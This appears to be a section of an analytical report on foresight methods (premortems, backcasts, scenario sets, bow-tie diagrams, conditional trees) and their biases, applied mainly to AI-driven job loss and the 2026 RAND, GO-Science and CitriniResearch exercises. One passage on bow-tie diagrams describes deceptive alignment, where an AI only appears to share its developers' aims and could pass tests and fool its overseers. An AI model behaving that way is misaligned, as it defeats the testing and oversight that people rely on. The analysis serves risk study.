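A premortem asks people to treat an event as certain and to look back on it, and Mitchell and colleagues also tested these two features separately. Certainty produced the additional reasons, while looking back made little difference by itself. This matters for the choice of method because backcasting is usually recommended for working backwards. A forward trace also treats its event as certain, so organisers could get some of the same benefit by pausing to ask how the event came about.

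In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested how a premortem affects confidence in a plan. According to Collins, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak, under five conditions. A premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or only cons. Confidence also recovered most in the premortem group after the students proposed solutions.

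Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, also tested the effect of assuming success. Their 53 students read a plan in which a university, after a possible security breach, gives everyone five days to change their email password. Some imagined that the plan had completely failed, some that it had completely succeeded, and some did an unrelated task. Those who imagined failure lost more confidence than the others. Those who imagined success didn't differ from those who did the unrelated task, perhaps because people who have just read a plan already picture it working.

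Given Koehler's review, the premortem seems to counter overconfidence by using the bias that comes from imagining an outcome. Assuming that a plan has failed makes failure seem more likely, just as assuming a Carter victory made a Carter victory seem more likely. This corrects people's judgement if they started out too confident, as planners often do. But some people who gather to backcast from an AI catastrophe come because they already think catastrophe is likely. If their estimate is already too high, the exercise could raise it further.

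There is better evidence that premortems help people find problems. In a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, had 45 minutes to identify risks in adding a new fuse to a torpedo. Expert judges scored the risks for creativity and plausibility, and the premortem teams produced more good ones than the brainstorming teams. The premortem teams were also better at naming the unexpected risks that people had missed in the real project the case was based on.

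*Improving Planning* (Peabody, 2017) tested how premortems affect performance as well as the lists people produce. Teams drawn from 52 army cadets completed six field exercises, half of them with a premortem and half with a standard military review of the plan. With the premortem, the teams committed fewer fouls, fixated less on one approach, and took no longer. But when 72 people evaluated an engineering plan, either with a premortem or by considering the worst case, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many reasons and solutions they produced. So part of the premortem's benefit may come from thinking seriously about failure, whatever the method.

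*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports a larger set of studies, in which 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure reduced their confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also led them to blame more of the failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and didn't make them more likely to do anything about the failure. An AI company that backcasts from a disaster might similarly think of reckless rivals and slow regulators before its own decision to release the model. People outside the company would have less reason to avoid blaming it.

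### Ranges and probabilities

Makers of end-state scenarios often reply that they avoid these problems by describing several futures, and the evidence partly supports them. Litchfield and Fan gave people a case about a burger chain whose employees steal food, and asked some of them for more than one explanation. Those people produced better and more detailed alternatives and were more willing to delay action while they looked for information. But having several good explanations could also make people feel that they didn't need more data. Officials who read five well-written scenarios may likewise feel that they have covered the possible futures.

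Two well-known results seem to conflict. Schoemaker's *Multiple scenario development* (1993) found that people tended to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with several scenarios. This is an improvement, since people are usually overconfident and give ranges that are too narrow. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who scored experts' political forecasts for two decades, reported a more worrying result in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had experts consider possible futures for countries such as Canada and Japan, break them into more specific scenarios and imagine how each could come about. Afterwards, their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one. The most open-minded experts, who generally forecast better than their colleagues, were the most susceptible.

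The two researchers probably got different results because they asked for different kinds of estimate. When people imagine an extreme future, it becomes more believable to them. If they are giving a range, they stretch it to include that future, and nothing else has to change. If they are giving probabilities for separate futures, they raise the one they have just imagined but tend not to lower the others by the same amount in total, as they should, because they are thinking about one future at a time. On this reading, Schoemaker and Tetlock observed the same tendency, which improved people's ranges but made their separate probabilities worse.

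Suppose officials at a ministry give four mutually exclusive worlds for 2035 probabilities of 30, 30, 25 and 15 percent, and expect between one and three million office jobs to disappear. They then spend a day imagining each world. Their range for the job losses widens to between half a million and six million, which may well be more realistic. Their probabilities rise to 40, 40, 35 and 30 percent, which must be wrong because they add up to 145 percent. If the ministry pays for protection against any world with a probability above 28 percent, it would have protected against two worlds before the exercise but would protect against all four afterwards.

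Dividing each figure by 1.45 brings the total back to 100, but the least likely world still gets 21 percent instead of 15, only because somebody described it in detail. Widening ranges can also cause problems. Lifland's 80 percent range for an automated coder runs to 2070, which is hard to plan with even if it reflects his actual uncertainty. The only way to tell whether people's ranges have become better, and not just wider, is to collect many of them and count how often the truth falls inside.

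### What to expect from each method

The evidence ratings in this table refer to the psychological effect itself. The evidence that the effect occurs to the same degree in AI exercises is weaker in every row.

| Method | Expected distortion | Direction | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward trace | The assumed event seems more likely after people have treated it as true | Too high | Moderate: Carroll and the studies in Koehler's review, mostly brief tasks |
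| Forward trace | The conditional probability pulls up the joint probability | Too high | Limited: an explanation that Tversky and Kahneman proposed for their results |
| End-state scenario or step-by-step story | Causes and motives make a detailed future seem more likely than its outcome alone | Too high | Strong: students and professional forecasters |
| Set of end-state scenarios, with probabilities | Each world gains probability and the others don't lose enough | Total above 100 percent | Moderate to strong: Tversky and Koehler, Tetlock's experts |
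| Set of end-state scenarios, with ranges | Ranges widen | Usually less overconfidence | Limited: Schoemaker |
| Backcast or fault tree | Causes missing from the diagram get too small a share | Too low for missing causes, too high for listed ones | Strong: students and mechanics |
| Backcast or fault tree | Listing many causes makes the outcome seem more likely | Too high | Strong for unpacking in general |
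| Backcast from failure | People lose confidence in the plan | Corrects optimists, may mislead pessimists | Moderate: several experiments, some of them small |
| Backcast from failure | People blame causes outside their control | Too little attention to their own choices | Moderate: four studies by Gandhi and colleagues |

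## Job loss from AI, examined by three methods

In 2026, three organisations published exercises about the danger that AI will take over office work faster than people can find other jobs. RAND had players start from an economic crisis and decide what to do. The British government's GO-Science described two worlds with equally capable AI, only one of which has mass unemployment. CitriniResearch, an investment research firm, wrote the history of a crash as though it had already happened. The exercises allow a rough comparison of the methods, though the groups differed in much more than method.

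### Twenty-six games about an economic crisis

Between April 2025 and May 2026, people from government, business and civil society played 26 RAND games in which advanced AI causes profound economic disruption. The games used two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society", both in RAND's short Day After format. Sytsma brings together the results.

In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers very fast, which could overwhelm existing safety nets. These 26 games don't amount to 26 independent warnings, because their premise was that AI had wrecked the economy, and people who have just heard that will naturally talk about unemployment.

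RAND's summary goes further, stating that the disruption "could outpace every tool the government currently has to respond". That may be true, but a two-hour discussion can't establish it. Players can report that they didn't think of a good enough tool. To learn whether one exists, somebody would have to find out how many new claims benefit offices can process in a week and how long a legislature takes to release money.

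The games are better at producing a list of things to prepare. Sytsma sorts what players wanted into issues, capabilities, playbooks and recommendations for a period in which social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might collapse. In the office AI example, weekly layoff figures would be a capability, and a legal process prepared in advance for extra benefit money would be a playbook.

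Technical control is an unusual item on that list. In GO-Science's Transformation Economy and in CitriniResearch's story, AI systems generally do what their owners want, and the problem is who gets the money. A government that expects to pay for benefits by taxing AI companies depends on those companies staying in control of their systems.

The choice of players matters too. In Robot Insurgency everyone played a senior official, so the natural answers were things a government could do. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) explain that RAND also looked at business and civil society because private firms do most of the advanced AI work and many of the effects occur where the state has little direct control. They drew on interviews, earlier research and five RAND-designed games. To take two invented examples, a bank could decide today on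 what terms it would suspend mortgage payments after mass layoffs, and a union could start its own count of lost jobs, both without waiting for a new law.

### The same AI with and without mass unemployment

GO-Science gave its Transformation Economy and Augmented Growth scenarios the same AI capability score, 3 out of 5, and described their AI in almost the same words. In both scenarios, AI can do most of what a remote worker does and can complete tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer, but people use it differently.

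| | Transformation Economy | Augmented Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 1: two American companies supply most users | 3: several American companies lead |
| Security | 4: systems are generally safe | 5: shared standards, defences mostly keep up |
| Adoption | 5: most firms automate many remote jobs | 4: firms must ration scarce computing power |
| Job displacement | 4: only half of displaced workers find new jobs | 2: overall unemployment is stable |
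| Cooperation | 1: Britain depends heavily on the United States | 5: allies agree on safety standards |
| Wages | Fall | Grow at rates last seen in the 2000s |
| Consumer spending | Falls, cancelling almost all the expected growth | Rises, which helps hospitality and construction |

The last two rows describe one mechanism running in opposite directions. In Augmented Growth, people in jobs exposed to AI become more productive and earn more, and their spending supports other people's jobs. In Transformation Economy, people lose their jobs or take pay cuts, so other businesses lose customers.

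GO-Science suggests several factors that could decide the direction. In Augmented Growth, laws and social expectations keep people involved in most tasks, most firms use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff, and a shortage of computing power, which governments usually treat as a problem to fix, gives the labour market time to adjust. But every score except capability differs between the two worlds, so comparing them can't show which difference matters most. Displacement is also one of the scores, so GO-Science chose how many jobs disappear and then described the consequences.

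How bad the job loss looks depends on the date a scenario describes. In Transformation Economy, AI reaches this level in 2029 and the scenario describes 2030, so it isn't surprising if half of the people who lost their jobs still haven't found work. GO-Science's outlook to 2040 gives two different outcomes for displaced workers. One paragraph has them finding jobs in care, hospitality and construction at much lower wages, which may stabilise unemployment, while the next has unemployment continuing to rise unless somebody intervenes.

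Transformation Economy is distinctive because a good share of what British firms save on wages leaves the country. Britain buys its AI from American companies. It also buys much of its cloud computing from elsewhere in Europe, because British energy is expensive and planning rules are tight. Tax revenue from wages falls while welfare spending rises, and under the rules of the exercise the government does nothing about either.

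### A crash remembered from 2028

CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) appeared on 22 February as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500 share index is 38 percent below its peak of October 2026. The firm calls this "a scenario, not a prediction" and credits the idea to its co-author, the investor Alap Shah. Events unfold roughly like this:

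1. In late 2025, AI gets good enough at coding that companies can build software they used to rent. Software firms have to cut prices, then staff.
2. Their customers cut staff as well, and cancel software licences because they pay per employee. Companies under threat from AI spend the savings on more AI.
3. From early 2027, AI shopping agents compare every price and avoid card fees. Delivery apps, insurers and card companies lose income.
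4. Former professionals take gig work and push down pay there. People who still have jobs save more in case they are next. A recession begins by the second quarter of 2027.
5. Software companies default on private loans. Life insurers turn out to hold many of these loans, paid for with households' retirement savings, and markets crash in November 2027.
6. By June 2028, house prices are falling in cities with many technology workers, and lenders wonder whether the safest mortgages are still safe.

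CitriniResearch's scenario is only partly a backcast. It starts with the disaster and sets out to reconstruct its causes, as in a premortem, but it gives a single route, and each step follows forward from the one before. A full backcast from 10 percent unemployment would also look at crashes with other causes, such as AI companies that borrow heavily and then fall short of expectations.

Assuming the disaster seems to have helped with the fifth step. Fund managers had said that private loans were safe because investors couldn't withdraw their money in a panic. Somebody who assumes that the loans caused a crash has to explain how. The memo's explanation is that insurance regulators could force a sale when depositors could not. GO-Science's description of 2030 has nothing this specific about the financial system.

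The same device makes weak claims sound settled. The usual objection to forecasts of mass unemployment is that new technology has always created new jobs. The memo's narrator calls this the most convincing argument "at the time" and then reports that AI made dozens of roles obsolete for every new one it created. There is no evidence for that ratio, because the narrator is describing events that haven't happened. Invented headlines credited to Bloomberg, Reuters, the *Financial Times* and the Department of Labor have a similar effect. The Department of Labor headline puts weekly claims for unemployment benefit at 487,000, "highest since April 2020". That comparison is wrong, because actual claims were still above 487,000 a year after April 2020.

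The memo's narrator says that a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment reduced discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. By the memo's own numbers, white-collar workers account for about 75 percent of such spending, so if 2 percent of them stopped it altogether, the fall would be 1.5 percent. The rest must come from frightened people who still have jobs, or from layoffs that hit the highest earners hardest. CitriniResearch assumes both. In Transformation Economy, by contrast, entry-level hiring collapses while demand for experienced experts holds up, and junior staff have less to spend. A treasury that read both exercises would have good reason to collect data on how much people earned before losing their jobs to AI.

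In the story, output per hour is growing by about October 2026 at rates not seen since the 1950s, but AI had no large effect on actual GDP or employment by then. The story's surge in unemployment comes in 2027, so it is too early to judge that part.

Three days after the memo came out, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this "self-published work of fiction" had partly caused that week's fall in the market. Investors had already sold shares several times over AI fears, so it is hard to say how much the memo contributed. If it did move prices, it is a small example of people reacting to an event before it happens.

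### Whether spending would collapse

The best-known reply came from Frank Flight at Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, Flight used real-time economic evidence and accused the writers of ignoring the fundamentals of macroeconomics. Evidence from February 2026 can show that no crisis had started, but CitriniResearch says this itself in the memo's closing lines. The objection from economic theory matters more because the memo depends on lost wages leading to lost spending.

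An example in the memo makes this easy to test. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Employees have lost $30 million, and if they would have spent 90 percent of it, other businesses lose $27 million in sales. But AI suppliers have gained $15 million, and the company has saved another $15 million. If the suppliers spend all of their gain on chips, electricity and construction, and the company's owners spend 40 percent of the savings, that adds back $21 million, so total spending falls by $6 million.

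If competition forces the company to pass its savings on to customers, and they spend 90 percent of the money, total spending rises by $1.5 million. If the owners keep the savings but the AI suppliers are abroad, spending at home falls by $21 million. The percentages are invented, and the example ignores benefits and new jobs. The last case is close to Britain's position in Transformation Economy, and it suggests that a country that imports its AI is at greater risk of a slump than the United States, where the memo is set.

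CitriniResearch tends to count the losses from cheaper services and overlook the gains. In the memo, the commission for a home buyer's agent falls from at least 2.5 percent to less than 1 percent. On a $500,000 house, the buyer saves at least $7,500, which can go on furniture or restaurants. The narrator treats the lower commission only as the ruin of another profession. "Ghost GDP", the memo's name for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates, has a similar problem. Output enters those accounts because somebody bought it, invested in it or added it to inventory, and it counts as somebody's income.

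*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy up to 2030 and finds that mass unemployment could coincide with a boom. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Labour's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent, close to the 46 percent in the memo, but GDP grows by 15 percent a year. Two years at that rate would make the economy 32 percent larger, so 45 percent of it would be about as much as 60 percent was before. Workers as a group would have roughly the same income to spend, though many would have far less.

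The Anthropic Institute, which published this paper, belongs to an industry that would like to be associated with 15 percent growth. The model also focuses on production, innovation and the search for new jobs, so it is better suited to studying growth than to finding a financial panic. It doesn't refute the memo, but it shows that mass layoffs alone don't lead to a recession. GO-Science's Take-Off scenario likewise combines unemployment above recession levels with growth as fast as in the post-war boom.

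The memo's central claim is that the layoffs feed on themselves in a loop with "no natural brake". A loop can feed on itself and still come to a stop. Suppose AI eliminates 2 percent of jobs, and each round of losses causes another round half as large. The total approaches 4 percent:

$$2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = \frac{2}{1 - 0.5} = 4$$

Total losses grow without limit only if each round is at least as large as the last. CitriniResearch gives reasons the rounds might be large, such as the low cost of AI compared with staff, but never estimates the size of each round relative to the one before. Anyone using the scenario needs that ratio more than the 10.2 percent figure.

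One step holds up well. The memo describes federal revenue as essentially a tax on human time and puts it 12 percent below forecast in early 2028. Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a RAND brief, confirms that taxes on labour provide two-thirds of federal revenue. In the memo, labour's share of GDP falls from 56 to 46 percent. If total GDP stays on its expected path, taxes on labour fall in proportion and nothing replaces them, the loss is

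$$\frac{56 - 46}{56} \times \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.12$$

This is the memo's own figure. A recession would increase the loss, and taxes on higher profits would reduce it. The calculation can't show that labour's share will fall that far, but a finance ministry can take the step from lower wages to lower revenue seriously without accepting the rest of the memo's scenario. GO-Science includes the same step, which doesn't depend on a financial crash.

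### How much the method explains

| | Distinctive contribution | Left out | Sounded too settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sytsma: forward from a crisis | What government, business and civil society would want ready | How likely the crisis is, and futures in which most people keep their jobs | The disruption could outpace every existing tool |
| GO-Science: a complete world | Job losses at home, profits abroad | British policy, and most of the path to 2030 | Lost demand cancels almost all the growth |
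| CitriniResearch: back from a crisis | The route from software loans to household savings | Other causes of a crash, and what people gain from lower prices | The loop has no natural brake |

Only some of the table's entries follow from how the methods work. Players who take a crisis as given can't learn how likely it is, and a narrator who looks back on a crash has to report that everything that could have prevented it failed.

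Other entries have more to do with the country than the method. GO-Science noticed profits going abroad because it works for a government that would be buying AI from foreign companies. CitriniResearch writes mainly about the United States, where many of those profits would arrive. It describes much the same problem as GO-Science when it turns to India, where software exports shrink and the rupee falls 18 percent against the dollar in four months. A British team working back from a crash would probably have found the problem too, while an American team describing a complete world might have missed it.

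Audience and purpose also explain a good deal. CitriniResearch's readers own shares, so the memo names dozens of companies and follows their debts. The firm sells research and benefits from being noticed, and a memo describing a mild slowdown wouldn't have gone viral. GO-Science left out British policy so officials could test their own policies. RAND wanted to know what decision-makers lack, and Girven describes the aim of its games as "not prediction but preparedness". A RAND team could instead use the same two hours to have players estimate how many people would lose their jobs.

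The exercises may also have influenced one another. The memo was famous by the end of February 2026, and RAND's games continued until May, so later players could have read it. GO-Science published in June. In Transformation Economy, as in the memo, AI ruins software-as-a-service companies and other businesses that earn their money as intermediaries. GO-Science may have reached this conclusion independently, but the overlap shouldn't count as two separate findings.

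We can't separate these explanations with three cases because each method appears only once, with its own authors, readers and purpose. Any difference between the exercises therefore fits several explanations equally well. The strongest evidence comes from within a single exercise, where the same office, using the same method for the same readers, described one world in which capable AI causes mass unemployment and another in which it doesn't. This suggests that the method didn't determine whether people kept their jobs.

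## Joining the methods and checking the result

Each of the job-loss exercises would have been better with a step borrowed from another. CitriniResearch could have listed other causes of a crash, for example, and RAND's players could have tried their advice in a world where AI is cheap and has many suppliers. Some RAND groups already add a short backcast to their games. All of the more thorough ways to combine the methods take extra work.

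### Causes on the left, effects on the right

A *bow-tie diagram* has one event in the middle. A fault tree on the left leads from possible causes to the event, and an event tree on the right leads from the event to its consequences. Analysts then add preventive safeguards on the left, which make the event less likely, and protective safeguards on the right, which limit the damage if it happens.

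*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which people lose control of a powerful AI agent. The causes include rapid self-improvement and deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its developers' aims. The preventive safeguards are adversarial testing, limits on computing power, and tools for inspecting the system's inner workings. The protective safeguards are an international shutdown protocol, human oversight and a response plan.

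A bow-tie diagram can be misleading because it shows safeguards as separate barriers. An AI system deceptive enough to pass the tests beforehand may also fool the people who oversee it afterwards. Touzet and colleagues warn that analysts can't judge whether a system is safe by assessing its parts separately.

In the office example, the mass loss of office pay is a better middle event than the launch, because all three routes lead to it. A diagram with the launch in the middle would have no place for slow erosion or a financial crisis, since neither involves a launch. Longer notice periods, lower taxes on hiring and larger bank reserves go on the left, where each acts mainly on one route. Income support goes on the right, where it can help whatever the cause.

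A bow-tie diagram won't correct a poor choice of risk. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers of AI agents and had each complete a bow-tie. In the interviews, the developers concentrated on risks close to their products, such as agents breaking their rules, and paid less attention to wider harms such as job displacement. Each bow-tie covered a risk the developer's team had already tried to reduce, so the exercise was unlikely to bring up a neglected one. Many of the developers' safeguards also limited the autonomy that made the agents useful.

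### What a safeguard is worth

Suppose a government arranges income support in advance, with the law passed and the staff trained. After a launch and mass layoffs, the chance that income support fails is then 0.2 instead of 0.5. In the forward trace, the probability of failure given a launch falls from 0.15 to

$$0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.06$$

This is a reduction of 60 percent. But the launch has a probability of only 0.3, and it is one of three routes to mass destitution. Suppose the law releases the money only after an AI launch. The probability of the sudden route then falls from 0.045 to 0.018, the other two stay at 0.06 and 0.03, and the total is

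$$1 - (1 - 0.018)(1 - 0.06)(1 - 0.03) \approx 0.105$$

The total was 0.129 before the measure, so it reduces the risk of mass destitution by 19 percent. An official who saw only the forward trace and announced a 60 percent cut would overstate the measure's effect by a factor of three.

That could lead a minister to overpay. If mass destitution would do $400 billion of damage, the measure prevents about $10 billion of that on average. A minister who applied the 60 percent to the whole risk would expect the measure to prevent $31 billion, and would be willing to pay $15 billion for it.

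The full diagram also suggests a small change that could improve the measure. If the law released the money whenever claims outgrew the offices' capacity, whatever the cause, the measure could help on all three routes. If it worked equally well on each, the total would fall to about 5.3 percent, a reduction of 59 percent. The drafters would have to account for slow erosion, because claims might rise every year without ever jumping in a single week.

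These figures ignore side effects. Firms might cut staff more readily if they knew the state was prepared. If that raised the chance of mass layoffs after fast adoption from 0.6 to 0.7, the probability of failure given a launch would be 0.07 instead of 0.06.

### Where the probabilities come from

Touzet and colleagues complain that most researchers on AI risk either build scenarios or estimate probabilities, and seldom connect the two. They want each scenario to name the hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the points where safeguards may work or fail, and the final harm. Analysts can then estimate a probability for each step. CitriniResearch's memo lays out the causal order well, but all its safeguards fail, and it includes no estimate of how likely that is.

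There is little historical data on AI disasters, so many of the estimates have to come from experts. Touzet and colleagues recommend structured procedures such as the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own. It helps to give the experts a measurement of the system's behaviour that serves as indirect evidence of risk, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) calls a *key risk indicator*. In one study, cybersecurity experts saw which tasks an AI model could solve and estimated how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete one step of an attack. For the office AI, labour economists could see what share of invoices it processes without errors before estimating layoffs.

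Experts can also give ranges instead of single figures. In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer picks a value from each range, works out the result and repeats this thousands of times. If each of the three probabilities in the original forward chain is equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, the results run from 0.036 to 0.392. The average is still 0.15 if the three errors are unrelated, but it rises to 0.214 if the experts are wrong in the same direction about all three.

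Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current AI risk models assume such quantities are independent. They think this assumption is rarely justified. For example, a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But checking every pair soon becomes impractical, because five quantities form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

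Workshop participants therefore doubted that very detailed models are worth building while data is so poor. This partly conflicts with Touzet and colleagues' wish for complete causal chains, although the two papers share some authors. A reasonable compromise is to use a detailed chain to look for safeguards and a simpler one to estimate the total risk.

Jackson and colleagues also suggest building several models with different assumptions. One team might put the risk of mass destitution at 13 percent and another at 30 percent, and both might still agree that a law covering all three routes is better than one tied to a launch. The minister needs that ranking more than either percentage. But the agreement is much weaker evidence for the ranking if one team copied its assumptions from the other.

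Some safeguards can be tested without probabilities. The US Navy's submarine safety programme requires evidence from measurements and tests for certification, and doesn't accept probability estimates because nobody can verify them. A government could similarly spend a week sending its benefit offices dummy claims at five times the usual rate of real ones, and see whether the payments go out.

### One event in several worlds

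Participants in a forward trace usually work in a single world, and many end-state scenarios contain no sudden event. Organisers can combine the two methods in a grid, with events as rows, worlds as columns and a short forward trace in each cell. This is a systematic version of GO-Science's advice to try out sudden shocks in each of its worlds.

The grid below uses a world like today's and the two 2035 worlds from the opening example. In the world with two owners, former clerks work in care and delivery, and the treasury depends on what the two AI companies agree to pay.

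| Event | World like today's | Many sellers, public dividend | Two owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots can do care and delivery work at a tenth of the wage | Carers and drivers claim benefits, and some retrain for office work | Pay falls, but the dividend still arrives | Former clerks lose a second occupation, and the treasury has to ask the two companies for more |
| A cyberattack stops bank payments for a week | Wages and benefits arrive late | Everybody's dividend is late on the same day | Only the two companies can restore payments, and they can name their price |
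| AI shares lose 60 percent of their value | Pension funds lose money | Weak suppliers close and customers switch | The treasury loses much of its income and may have to rescue a company |

Cheap robots are a manageable problem in the world with a dividend and a disaster in the world with two owners. The last column also shows that the government's dependence on two companies makes every event worse, which participants would miss if they traced events only from today's world. A way to pay people without the banks in an emergency would be useful in all three worlds.

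The main drawback is the time required. If each cell took a two-hour game with 13 players, this small grid would need 234 player hours, and a grid of ten events and GO-Science's five worlds would need 50 games. Organisers could fill in most cells through a short discussion and run games only for the events whose effects differ most between worlds.

*Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* (Virmajoki and Laakkonen, 2024) proposes a related method. One set of scenarios describes how AI might develop, and a separate set describes how a society or organisation might change. People then "inject" the AI scenarios into the social ones.

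They argue for this with a thought experiment. The atomic bomb arrived at the end of a world war and then shaped the Cold War. If scientists had made it possible in the early 1930s, it would have arrived during the Depression, as Hitler was taking power and Japan was expanding in Asia. Someone who understood only the physics could not have foreseen the consequences in either case.

Their own worked example is much less dramatic. It concerns software that finds connections between research fields, in universities that either encourage work across disciplines or don't. Where universities encourage such work, the software speeds up collaboration and may help create new fields, though researchers may rely on it too much. At other universities, few people use it. The separate sets therefore produce a world with capable AI and low adoption, a combination that none of GO-Science's five worlds has.

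However, technology and society don't develop separately. The United States accelerated its nuclear research after scientists warned that Germany might build a bomb, so the political situation helped determine when the bomb arrived. Virmajoki and Laakkonen acknowledge that society shapes technology, but a grid has a cell for every combination, including ones where that society would never have built that AI. A team that uses their method still needs to check the combinations for consistency. It should also give each AI development a date, because participants can't trace what happens in the week after an undated condition such as "advanced AI exists".

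### Questions that would change the forecast

A set of scenarios is more useful if planners can tell early which one they are heading for. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal by Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock to write clusters of forecasting questions for this purpose. In GO-Science's scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable, but wages rise in one and fall in the other, so a good question would be whether pay is rising in the jobs most exposed to AI.

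*Conditional trees* are a way to find such questions and measure how useful they are. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested the method on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asking which earlier events would most change their estimates, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Forecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The method works backward from a catastrophe to possible earlier events, then forward from those events to the chance of catastrophe.

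McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by the share of the uncertainty about extinction that its answer would remove on average. The opening example shows how this works. Job losses have a probability of 14 percent, which rises to 50 percent with a launch and falls to 5 percent without one. A launch has a probability of 20 percent. With H as a standard measure of uncertainty, which is zero for a certainty and highest at 50 percent, the score is

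$$\frac{H(0.14) - \left[0.2\,H(0.5) + 0.8\,H(0.05)\right]}{H(0.14)} \approx 0.27, \qquad H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Learning whether there will be a launch would remove about 27 percent of the uncertainty about job losses. Learning whether an event with a 1 percent chance of happening will occur would remove only about 4 percent, even if that event would raise the probability of job losses to 90 percent. A question about a likely event can therefore be more useful than one about an unlikely event that would greatly change the forecast.

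The superforecasters found the interview-based questions about events by 2030 nine times as informative, on average, as popular AI questions from forecasting sites. This is encouraging, but only seven or eight people took part in the comparison, and the popular questions weren't written to help forecast extinction.

For 2030, superforecasters and experts both gave the highest score to the question of whether AI systems would shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections, the internet, housing or jobs. The superforecasters' average score was only 3.6 percent, and most of that came from one person, who thought the event very unlikely but would have raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. The two groups disagreed about other questions, such as whether the world would still lack a safe AGI by 2070, which scored nearly 15 percent among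 the experts and 0.4 percent among the superforecasters. The experts put the chance of extinction at 16.8 percent on average, and the superforecasters at 0.25 percent.

The experts thought extinction would be almost twice as likely if AI shut people out in this way. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why, since such a warning might also frighten governments into action. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. In another of its projects, which involved many of the same people, the group most worried about AI thought warnings with many deaths would make extinction less likely. Whether a disaster weakens a society or provokes it to act may therefore depend on the kind of disaster.

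The exercise may also have changed the forecasts it was meant to measure. Some months later, seven superforecasters estimated the risk for 16 combinations of events, and their average estimate for extinction was 0.94 percent. Two had raised their estimates about fourfold, and the other five hadn't changed theirs. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the two may have reacted to recent events or to thinking through the scenarios. If the scenarios were the cause, this is the same effect Carroll found when students imagined an election result.

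The method takes a lot of work, and conditional forecasts are difficult. At first, the forecasters often committed the conjunction fallacy. The survey software detected these errors and prompted them to answer again, a check any organiser could easily copy. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) is a shorter public version with the extinction question and four of the most informative indicators.

Like other backcasts, a tree about extinction leaves out the harm done by lesser events. In such a tree, the exclusion of millions of people from their bank accounts counts only as a clue to something worse, although it would already be a disaster for them.

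### Checks for any AI futures report

Most readers can't redo the analysis in a report about the future of AI, but they can ask five questions about it.

1. *How likely is the event itself?* If the writers give only the probability of harm after the event, readers should multiply it by the probability of the event before comparing it with other risks. RAND's games, for example, don't include that probability.

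2. *What did the writers hold fixed?* Government policy and the speed of adoption are the most important things to look for. It also helps to ask whether a weaker version of the event would have come first and given people time to react.

3. *Which routes to the same harm involve no sudden event?* Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds because they cover only some of the possible scenarios, though that holds only if the probabilities for the listed routes aren't too high.

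4. *Did the writers link the contexts?* Chapters on banks and on public finances, for example, may each take the other for granted. If the writers multiplied probabilities, each one should take the earlier steps as given.

5. *What observation would count against the report, and when could anyone make it?* Nobody can test a model of human extinction against past extinctions, but many of the steps towards a disaster have dates. CitriniResearch's unemployment surge is due in 2027, so readers can check it within about a year. If a report would fit rising and falling unemployment equally well, it gives a labour ministry no reason to prepare for one rather than the other.
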